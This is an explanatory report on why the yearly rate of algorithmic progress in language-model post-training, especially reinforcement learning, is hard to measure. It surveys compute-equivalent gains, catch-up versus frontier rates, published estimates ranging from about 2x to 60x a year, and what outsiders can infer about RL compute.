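# Why the rate of algorithmic progress in post-training is hard to measure

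## What does "algorithmic progress in post-training" mean?

Algorithmic progress is the part of AI's improvement that comes from better methods rather than more computing power. Researchers usually express it as the reduction in computation needed to reach a given level of ability. If developers need a third as much as they did last year, methods have improved threefold. Post-training is everything developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text. Most importantly, they let it attempt tasks with checkable answers and adjust it towards the attempts that succeed. Algorithmic progress in post-training therefore means getting the same ability from less post-training computation, or more ability from the same amount. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading because better training data counts too, so Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, prefers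 "software progress" in its newsletter. Several groups have estimated the yearly reduction in computation for the earlier phase, pretraining. There is no reliable figure for post-training, although outside estimates suggest that the leading companies now put a large share of their computing power into it.

### From base model to finished model

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are chunks of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). Repeating the prediction produces an answer one token at a time. In pretraining, the model predicts tokens across an enormous stock of text. After each batch, an optimizer slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Xiaomi pretrained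 the model described in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) on 27 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers and code.

Loss, or log-perplexity, is a model's average error in predicting tokens of text it has not trained on, so lower is better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but makes a poor assistant because it may follow a question with more questions.

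Post-training starts from a pretrained model. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three methods. In fine-tuning on examples, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers, as in pretraining but on a small, selected dataset. Preference training suits qualities that are easier to recognise than to write down. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns from the comparisons to score answers, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score well. OpenAI's InstructGPT made this approach standard. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

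Reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards replaces human judges with programs on tasks that programs can grade. For example, a program can check whether a mathematical answer matches the reference answer or whether code passes its tests.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose the training task is a competition problem whose answer is 204. The task, the setting in which the model attempts it and the checker that scores the attempt together make up an RL environment. The model writes eight solutions, called rollouts, which differ because it draws each token at random according to its probabilities. The checker gives 1 to the three rollouts that end in 204 and 0 to the other five, so the average score is 0.375. A correct rollout scores 0.625 above that average and a wrong one 0.375 below it. In proportion to these differences, the optimizer raises the probability of the tokens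 in the correct rollouts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. The slightly changed model then attempts the next batch of tasks.

This comparison within a group is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for the RL stage of its latest models (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Recipes differ in what they add. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains one common addition, a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

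If all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, no rollout stands out from the average and the model learns nothing from the task. The choice of tasks therefore matters as much as the algorithm, and the tasks have to suit the model's current level. Xiaomi, for instance, filtered some of its tasks by how often a model passed them. Generating the rollouts also takes time and computation, and Xiaomi's engineers call it the main bottleneck of RL. It takes even more when the task is to repair a real software project, because one rollout may involve opening files, running commands and editing code before the tests can check the result. When no program can check the result, Xiaomi has another language model grade it against written criteria, which makes the reward less certain.

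Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it answers, and it grows with the length of the model's reasoning. RL partly determines how much computation each answer takes. For example, DeepSeek trained its V4 models for three levels of reasoning effort by applying different length penalties and different limits on text length during RL. A rise in test scores after RL may therefore come with an increase in inference compute.

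### How recipes changed

A recipe is the full set of choices behind a training run: algorithm, settings, data and the order of stages. The standard recipe in 2022 followed InstructGPT in fine-tuning the model on roughly 10,000 examples, training a reward model, and then running RL against that reward model. By 2024 the quantities had grown to about a million examples and a million preference pairs in Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, according to Lambert's textbook. Tülu 3 also included a small round of RL on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale RL the main stage, with fine-tuning before and after it.

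Recipes in 2026 split the work among specialist models. Xiaomi first fine-tunes one general model, then trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and web search, mostly by RL, and finally combines their skills in a single model by distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In Xiaomi's version, the student generates its own answers and the relevant specialist scores every token, which provides much more feedback than one score per rollout. This works well, though unevenly. On a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) taken from the 2025 American AIME mathematics contest, the student improved from 89.3% to 94.1%, matching its best teacher. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, it scored 45.4%, below the teacher's 51.7%. DeepSeek-V4 also ends with this kind of distillation, which replaces the mixed RL stage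 used for its predecessor. Lambert counts nine specialists behind the model Kimi K3, but says laboratories are far from unanimous about the method.

A comparison between post-training recipes from 2022 and 2026 therefore involves different stages, data and numbers of models all at once.

### Putting a number on a better recipe

Benchmark scores are the usual evidence that a recipe has improved, but they can mislead in at least two ways. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them. It is contaminated when test problems, or close copies, are in the training data, so a high score may reflect memorization. Even gains on sound benchmarks are hard to compare, because ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a general-knowledge test need not represent the same improvement.

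Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) got around this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* by converting scores into compute. They measured the performance of two models trained with the same compute C, one with a new technique and one without. They then estimated the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match the one with it. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. For example, if the old recipe needs 100 units of compute to reach a given score and the new one needs 25, the gain is 4x. Multiplying training compute by the gain gives effective compute, so 100 units with the new recipe are equivalent to 400 with the old one.

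The size of a post-training gain depends on which compute is counted. If pretraining took 900 units and RL took 100, and a new RL recipe reaches the same score with 25, the gain is 4x on RL compute alone. On the whole training run, which shrinks from 1,000 units to 925, it is about 1.08x. Davidson and colleagues instead estimated how much bigger the original, general training run would have had to be to produce the same improvement. By that measure, post-training that uses little compute can appear to give an enormous gain. They put InstructGPT's extra training at about 0.31% of the original compute and its gain at more than 3,900x for following instructions, more than 130x on some other language tests, and nothing on many more. They ran no experiments of their own and treat each figure as rough. (They also count prompting tricks and tools as "post-training enhancements", a wider category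 than post-training in the sense used here.) The estimates still vary so much between tests that it is hard to give a single figure for InstructGPT's gain.

A compute-equivalent gain measures the effect of one innovation, or the total effect of several, and becomes a yearly rate only when someone spreads it over a period of time. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* cites a clear example. Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented 15 image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, had fallen 44-fold. That total corresponds to efficiency doubling every 16 months, or growing about 1.7x a year. Over short periods, the conversion can be very misleading. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as one month's progress and compounding it over twelve months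 gives a rate of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold a year, an interpretation that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns against.

The yearly rise in capability is a different measure, because it includes every cause. When the best score on a test climbs from 40% to 70% in a year, developers may have found better methods, but they have probably also spent more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out the conventional way to separate the two, using the formula C = A · T. T is training compute, C is an index of capability that would be proportional to T if methods did not change, and A is whatever remains. If C rises twelvefold while compute rises fourfold, A has risen threefold. Economists estimate productivity growth in the same way, as the growth in output that labour and capital do not explain. The method has the same weakness in both cases, because the remainder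 includes the effects of everything that nobody measured. For post-training, that could mean longer reasoning at answer time or a better base model.

The formula also assumes that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives evidence from pretraining that some improvements save more as training runs get larger. The compute budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1x a year, so part of any measured yearly rate may come from existing methods saving more in larger runs.

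### Catching up and reaching new levels

Developers can use a better recipe to reach an old level of performance at lower cost, so that more of them can afford it, or to reach a higher level on the same budget. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the first the access effect and the second the performance effect. People who ask about the rate of progress may mean either, and the answers can differ widely.

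*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress by how each can be measured. Catch-up progress concerns how long it takes for another model to match a capability level that some model has already reached, using less compute. Release dates, benchmark scores and compute estimates are enough to measure it. Frontier progress concerns how fast better methods help models reach new capability levels, for a given growth in compute. Measuring it requires a counterfactual, such as how well the methods of 2023 would perform with the compute budget of 2026. Nobody trains that model, so researchers train a series of smaller ones with the old methods and extrapolate.

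DeepSeek's R1 is an example of catch-up. It came close to OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, within months of o1's release. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. This tenfold difference is uncertain because the o1 figure is a guess that assumes a particular base model and a small amount of post-training compute.

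Developers catching up to an existing level of capability have advantages that developers at the frontier lack. They know the level can be reached, and they can train on the stronger model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation lets others reach an existing level with less compute, but it doesn't give the developer of the strongest model a way to go beyond that level. On the other hand, as Scher also notes, better methods may matter most at the frontier if extra compute helps less and less there. Still, the catch-up rate is a poor proxy for the frontier rate wherever distillation is common, and it is very common in post-training in 2026.

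Forecasters need the frontier rate because it indicates how far AI could advance if computing budgets stopped growing, or if AI systems took over much of the research into better methods. The catch-up rate affects how long a capability remains limited to a few developers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which progress of 3x a year reduces the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to train a model from 10,000 in 2022 to about 1,000 in 2024. Rules that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute would stop covering models of a given capability as the compute needed to train them fell. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3x to 60x a year. The compute needed for a given capability would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years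 at 3x, or in less than fourteen months at 60x. Most of the estimates behind that range rest largely on pretraining, and Epoch AI's newsletter says developers publish too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to work out a trend.

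## How is progress measured in pretraining, and what happens when the method is applied to post-training?

To estimate how fast methods improve, researchers need to know the training compute, capability and release date of many models. Release dates are easy to find. Outsiders can estimate training compute from the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, but developers often don't publish both figures. The measure of capability has to remain usable for years so that the oldest and newest models can be compared on the same test. Loss on a fixed collection of text meets this requirement fairly well, but most benchmarks don't, since recent ones tend to saturate within a year or two.

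Measuring progress by loss still leaves some choices open. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that a "level of performance" may depend on the test text, such as Penn Treebank or WikiText-103, and on the metric. For instance, log-perplexity has fallen fairly steadily, while the amount of text that models can take in at once has followed a different trend.

### Following the cheapest model

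In the simpler of the two common methods, researchers choose a level of capability and find the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. They plot these models' compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the yearly fall in compute. If a level took 100 units of compute in January 2024, 30 in January 2025 and 9 in January 2026, the compute required fell by a factor of about 3.3 each year.

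Scher did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He took training compute from Epoch AI's estimates and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of widely used benchmarks, and fitted a separate line for each of several index levels. On the median line, the required compute falls 16x a year, halving about every three months. A mean of the same lines, using Scher's own subjective weights for the levels, gives about 60x a year, or a halving about every two months.

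The individual lines differ far more. One falls about 30,000x a year, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. That line begins with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025 and ends less than seven months later, so converting its drop to an annual rate magnifies it. About a week after Grok 3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less estimated compute. Methods can hardly have improved that much in a week, so xAI probably used an unusually large amount of compute for the result it got. Without Grok 3, the rate is still about 3,000x a year.

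*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a similar exercise with overlapping bands of capability. One band gave a fall of 3x a year, and the next band up gave 400x. The median of the ten bands was about 10x. The researchers put the exercise in an appendix because they thought the method was too unreliable. Medians are less affected by extreme slopes, so the medians of 10x and 16x are more believable than any single slope, but each line still depends on a handful of models.

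Scher's scores include the effects of post-training, but his compute estimates mostly cover pretraining. A developer who raises a score by using a lot of compute on RL therefore appears to have found a more efficient method. Scher expects this to matter little for most of his models, because he thinks their post-training took less than a tenth of their pretraining compute, but he names Grok 4 as an exception. His overall estimate, which also draws on other people's estimates, is 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. These figures all concern catch-up, so they don't give the rate at the frontier.

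### Fitting capability to compute and time

The alternative is to fit a single formula, in which capability depends on compute and time, to data from all the models at once. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) is the standard example for pretraining. It uses more than 200 evaluations of language models on WikiText and Penn Treebank, from 2012 to 2023. An ordinary scaling law predicts loss from the number of parameters and training tokens. The paper adds the year to the formula, so that a later model can reach a lower loss than an earlier one with the same number of parameters and tokens.

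They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval from 2 to 22 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8x a year, which most people round to 3x. The interval for the annual gain is 1.5x to 64x. The figure is now mainly of historical interest, because the data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining.

To study newer models, the researchers behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* first needed a measure of capability that outlives any single benchmark. Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version of it as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

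score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores rise as capability increases. σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, given by σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores about 73%, and a model two units above it scores about 98%.

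The researchers estimated C, D and α from benchmark scores alone. They chose the values that reproduced 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with the smallest squared error. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together, much as shared opponents let us rank chess players who have never met. Models with three or fewer results provided too few links, so the researchers dropped them. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. ECI uses the same approach with different units.

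A single number inevitably leaves out some differences. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall capability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. Still, the scale covers a much longer period than most benchmarks can.

With a capability value for each model, the researchers could estimate the effect of better methods. They used the formula

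C = k · ln F + b,

where F is training compute. The number k gives the capability gained from a given multiplication of compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. Compute and methods have improved together over time, which makes their effects hard to separate. To isolate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe. Only three families had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. The researchers then calculated b for every model from its C and F. Among the most capable models of their time, with distilled models left out, b rose by 0.297 a year.

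The last step converts that rise into compute. To gain 0.297 units of capability without better methods, a developer would have to multiply training compute by a factor x, where 0.168 · ln x = 0.297. So x = e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9, which is the source of the paper's central estimate of 6x a year.

Because k is in the exponent, small differences in it change the estimate a lot. The estimate is 4x a year with Llama 2's k of 0.20 and 20x with Llama 3.1's 0.12. The researchers are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, but they couldn't explain it and so had no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three families, the range is 1x to 50x when statistical uncertainty is included. Scher objects that this method is no safer than his own because its most important step relies on twelve models, and he seems right about this.

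The estimate also depends on the choice of formula. When the researchers estimated k from all models at once, they got 2.7x a year, although this version attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. An ordinary regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20x. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) got 3x using another statistical method, according to the survey in Epoch AI's newsletter.

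| Estimate | Stage of training | Fall in compute per year | Range or interval | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Pretraining | about 3x | 1.5x to 64x (90%) | Statistical model |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | 3x | 2x to 40x (95%) | Statistical model |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | Mostly pretraining | 6x | 1x to 50x across model families | Statistical model |
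| Same paper, regression | Mostly pretraining | 20x | 7x to 40x (95%) | Statistical model |
| Same paper, direct observation | Mostly pretraining | 10x (median) | 2x to 400x across bands | Cheapest models |
| Scher, measured | Mostly pretraining | 16x (median) or 60x (weighted mean) | – | Cheapest models |
| Scher, overall judgement | Mostly pretraining | 20x | 2x to 200x (80%) | Judgement |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. From this direct comparison, Epoch AI estimates in its newsletter a rate of progress of about 2x to 5x a year, which is towards the lower end of the table.

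### Unequal developers and growing training runs

The statistical models usually assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill objects that this assumption is plainly false and can make the result too high or too low.

Suppose one developer reaches a capability with 10 units of compute, and in the same year another developer, with worse methods, needs 100. If both had equally good methods, these results would imply that ten times as much compute made no difference. The fitted formula then attributes too little of the progress over the years to compute and too much to better methods, so the estimated rate is too high. If the developers with the best methods also use the most compute, the estimated rate is too low. Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's lead author, takes the objection seriously and accepts in Epoch AI's newsletter that the true growth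 rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

Improvements whose benefits grow with the size of the training run also pose a problem. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* contrasts two examples. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range, sped up the small networks of 2016 and remains common in large ones. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, helps small models little but large models a lot.

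The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* show how large this effect can be. Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs, a design common before 2017, and small transformers, the design that replaced it. They varied the size of the training runs but kept both designs the same. In the version of the paper that Ho discusses, the transformer was 6.3x more efficient than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A later version gives 7.9x and 29x at two levels of loss.

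The researchers then extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and estimated a total gain of 3,360x since 2012, or about 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scales. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the whole period might be only 20x. The experiments stopped several orders of magnitude short of the 2023 budgets, so the exact totals are highly uncertain. But the transformer's advantage did grow with scale within the range the experiments covered.

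If gains grow with scale, the yearly rate also depends on which older method researchers compare against. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. As developers train larger mixture-of-experts models, the models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. Their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2x, so progress by that measure is zero. The constant 2x is open to doubt, because two studies cited in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* put the advantage at 7x and 20x and find that it grows with compute. That would change the second rate, but the two comparisons would still give different rates for the same models.

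The scale at which algorithms are compared matters even over a single year. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026 it trains a new one with better algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company estimates, from how its 2025 algorithms perform at different scales, that they would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. The gain from better algorithms is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3x.

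Now the company uses the 2026 algorithms with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the previous year's budget. The resulting model is weaker, and the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it. The same change in algorithms now gives a gain of 2.5x.

The 3x figure measures how much compute the company saved on the model it built. The 2.5x figure measures how much the new algorithms would have helped if the company's budget had stayed the same. Davidson needs the second measure because he wants to know whether AI systems that do AI research could accelerate progress without more hardware. He guesses that companies compare models only a few months apart, which keeps the difference between the two measures small. Over the decade that Gundlach and colleagues studied, the difference is very large because budgets grew by many orders of magnitude.

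### What exists for post-training

For post-training, researchers lack both the compute data and an accepted measure to use in place of loss. The few published figures are therefore mostly estimates of how much a particular technique helped.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues published the earliest set of estimates in 2023. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, their figures for individual techniques usually fall between 5x and 30x. They predate reasoning models, so they are of little use for judging current RL.

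The only published yearly rate for post-training progress is 3x, from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic called this an informal estimate and gave no reasoning. The estimate matches the well-known pretraining figure, but the match is not evidence for either number.

The most informative estimate is in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, Epoch AI, 2025), which examines how much more pretraining compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a model OpenAI had trained with RL to reason at length before answering. GPT-4o, which was probably the model o1 was built from, had already been through the older kind of post-training, so the comparison measures what reasoning added to that.

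Ho and Berg started with the scores of OpenAI's GPT models on a benchmark and the compute used to pretrain them. They fitted a sigmoid through these points, which can be written as

score = σ(p + q · ln F),

where F is pretraining compute and p and q are numbers that set the position and steepness of the curve. Normally one would use such a curve to predict a score from a budget. Ho and Berg used it in reverse. They took o1's score, found the point on the curve with the same score, and read off the compute at that point. Dividing this by GPT-4o's training compute gave the compute-equivalent gain. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the result was about 9x.

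An invented example shows how sensitive the last step can be to small differences in score. Suppose the curve gives 50% at GPT-4o's compute and 75% at nine times as much. A reasoning model that scores 75% then has a gain of 9x, while a score of 90% corresponds to 81x and 95% to 361x. Going from 90% to 95% more than quadruples the gain because the curve flattens as it approaches 100%. On a nearly saturated benchmark, a few lucky answers could change the estimate severalfold.

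The calculation leaves out the compute used for reasoning training. Ho and Berg think this most likely added less than 20% to the total. Counting an extra 20% would lower the gain from 9x to 7.5x, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

They repeated the analysis on two mathematics benchmarks and with several other OpenAI reasoning models, including o3. Some of the pairs are guesses, since o3, for example, may descend from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. They also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that Anthropic had mainly added reasoning training to the older model. The gains for Claude ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. Data for other model families were even more limited. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few data points for a good curve, Llama had no clear reasoning model, and Gemini had no compute estimates.

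The size of the gain also depends on the benchmark. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mock AIME mathematics contest as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Scores on GeoBench and a creative writing test barely improved, perhaps because developers find it harder to train for such tasks or have put less effort into them.

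Two problems bias the estimates in opposite directions. Reasoning models use more compute when they answer, so some of the gain comes from inference compute rather than better training, which makes the estimates too high. But newer GPT models also had better pretraining methods than older ones, so the curve rises faster with compute than it would with unchanged methods. It therefore underestimates how much extra compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Ho and Berg call their figures highly uncertain but still see fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks. That seems fair, because different pairs of models and different tests point to a substantial gain, though none of them establishes its size.

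Converting a 10x gain into a yearly rate requires choosing the period over which it occurred. GPT-4o was released in May 2024 and the preview of o1 in September. A 10x gain over those four months is equivalent to 1,000x a year, but over the two and a half years between the InstructGPT paper and the o1 preview, it is about 2.5x a year. The measurement gives no reason to prefer either period, because it covers a single unusually important change and doesn't show how often such changes occur.

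To measure a rate, researchers would need to test each new generation of post-training against the same older recipe. They can't get the rate by multiplying the gains from separate techniques, because the techniques overlap. In the pretraining experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the individual gains multiplied to 21.7x, but all the changes together gave only 7.9x. Multiplying the 5x to 30x gains that Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated could easily overstate the combined gain in the same way.

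Scale complicates the comparison here too. Researchers have shown how gains in pretraining change with compute, but Forethought, a research organisation, knows of no similar work on RL with checkable rewards. It suspects that the gain from RL grows considerably with compute, because a model has to succeed at some tasks before RL can reinforce its successes, and small models tend to stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. If the gain does grow this way, two teams that test the same RL recipe on models of different sizes could correctly report very different gains.

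### A guess for training as a whole

Ho nevertheless estimates the rate of progress for all training compute, including post-training, in Epoch AI's newsletter. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He thinks progress is fast mainly because different methods are all consistent with rates of several times a year. Estimates from computer vision and the comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b also suggest fast progress. This agreement is some evidence, but weaker than it would be if the estimates were independent, because most of them use similar data and have the same gaps.

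Ho doubts his number because the data are sparse, the statistical assumptions are questionable, and none of the estimates fully captures post-training. Developers may also have improved their models more on benchmarks than on other work, although he thinks this calls for only a slight downward correction.

Ho also finds a rate of 10x a year hard to reconcile with what developers have changed. At that rate, methods would have become about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models don't look very different as algorithms. He thinks better data explains much of the gap and growing training runs explain some of the rest, but he isn't sure the two together are enough. The experiments on growing runs gave only about 2.2x a year in the version he used. Capabilities also kept improving during the latest year he considered, when training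 compute grew little.

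## How much compute goes into reinforcement learning, and who knows the figure?

Reinforcement learning (RL) probably explains much of the recent improvement that growth in total training compute can't. RL initially used so little compute that companies could increase the amount many times over without adding much to the total, but they have mostly kept the size of the increase secret. Companies have released a few ratios and some charts without numbers, and outside analysts have estimated the rest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has seen figures from Anthropic in confidence.

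### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to post-training.

Until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Developers then found ways of training reasoning models that made extra post-training compute worthwhile. Tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and took far less additional compute. For a model with 100 units of pretraining and 1 unit of post-training, tripling post-training adds 2 units, while tripling pretraining adds 200.

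In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, OpenAI spends $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could give the same overall performance, cutting the total cost about ninefold. These aren't OpenAI's figures, and the tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate that varies between benchmarks. Ho and Berg, also writing for Epoch AI, had already estimated a similar gain for reasoning models, so the tenfold figure isn't separate evidence.

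OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time and compute to run the experiments. Larger models take longer to run in RL environments, good training tasks take time to build, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though OpenAI could have got the same saving by distilling a large one. The explanation is plausible, but Epoch AI is inferring OpenAI's motives from outside the company.

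"Training compute" here means the compute used in the final training run, which produces the released model. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5. Projections by The Information, a news site, imply that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies could scale up the compute used for RL tenfold every four months. At that pace, RL would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months. At that point, tripling RL compute would double total training compute.

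### What outsiders can see

When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on AIME problems rising with training compute. The compute axis has no numbers. Readers can study the slope, as the philosopher Toby Ord has done with similar charts, but they can't work out how many FLOP OpenAI used.

Other disclosures are ratios. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing blog post by Digital Applied, reports that the coding company Cursor scaled up RL 20x for its model Composer 1.5 without changing the pretrained base. Cursor reportedly used more compute on RL than the base model's pretraining had taken. Even if this second-hand account is accurate, nobody can convert the ratio into FLOP without knowing the pretraining compute.

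Suppliers of training data also provide indirect evidence. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Scale AI's head of product for RL environments said that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This is a share of one supplier's work, not of compute, and training on a small RL dataset can take a lot of compute if the model attempts each task many times.

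SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, estimates that post-training rose from 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. Lambert's slides include a chart of these figures, which he credits to SemiAnalysis via OfficeChai, a news site. The figures for the later quarters are estimates, and the last quarter hadn't ended when SemiAnalysis made the chart.

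SemiAnalysis sells a forecasting model, the *Tokenomics Model*, that shows how the firm makes such estimates. It counts the AI chips available to each company, estimates how many tokens those chips can produce, and divides the demand for chips into inference and training. The chart may draw on this work. If so, the 55% depends on assumptions about chips, customers and revenue, and a mistake in any of them could change it.

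The chart's 55% figure for post-training is also easy to misread. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, the firm's founder, puts 50% of a leading lab's compute in research (testing new designs, data and settings), 10% in development (training the actual model) and 40% in inference. His 60% for research and development roughly matches the chart's 62% for pretraining and post-training. But if only 10% goes to training actual models, at least 45 of the 55 percentage points for post-training must be research.

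The rise from 5% to 55% is therefore decent evidence that companies have moved their effort to post-training, but it doesn't reliably show how much RL went into any particular model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* supports Patel's general picture. It finds that final training runs took a small share of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax.

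A training stage's share of compute also doesn't show how much the total has grown. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A stage whose share stayed the same would get about three times as much money, and its FLOP would grow even more because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar and per watt.

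Even well-informed outsiders are vague about how much compute RL used for a single model. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that pretraining for Anthropic's Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, and that RL used less than that. When the host suggested that RL had probably used more compute in total, Patel replied that the work was sequential and talked about the most power Anthropic had used at one time. Peak power doesn't settle which stage used more compute, because a run at 200 megawatts for two months uses less energy than one at 100 megawatts for five.

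### What belongs in the total

Even a company with complete records has to decide what counts as RL compute. A common rule of thumb is about 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and about 6 to train on it, counting only the parameters the model uses for that token. The rule omits the compute for attention over earlier text, so it understates the compute used by very long rollouts.

If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, generating a rollout of a million tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and training on it takes 6 × 10¹⁷. The narrowest reasonable count is therefore 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

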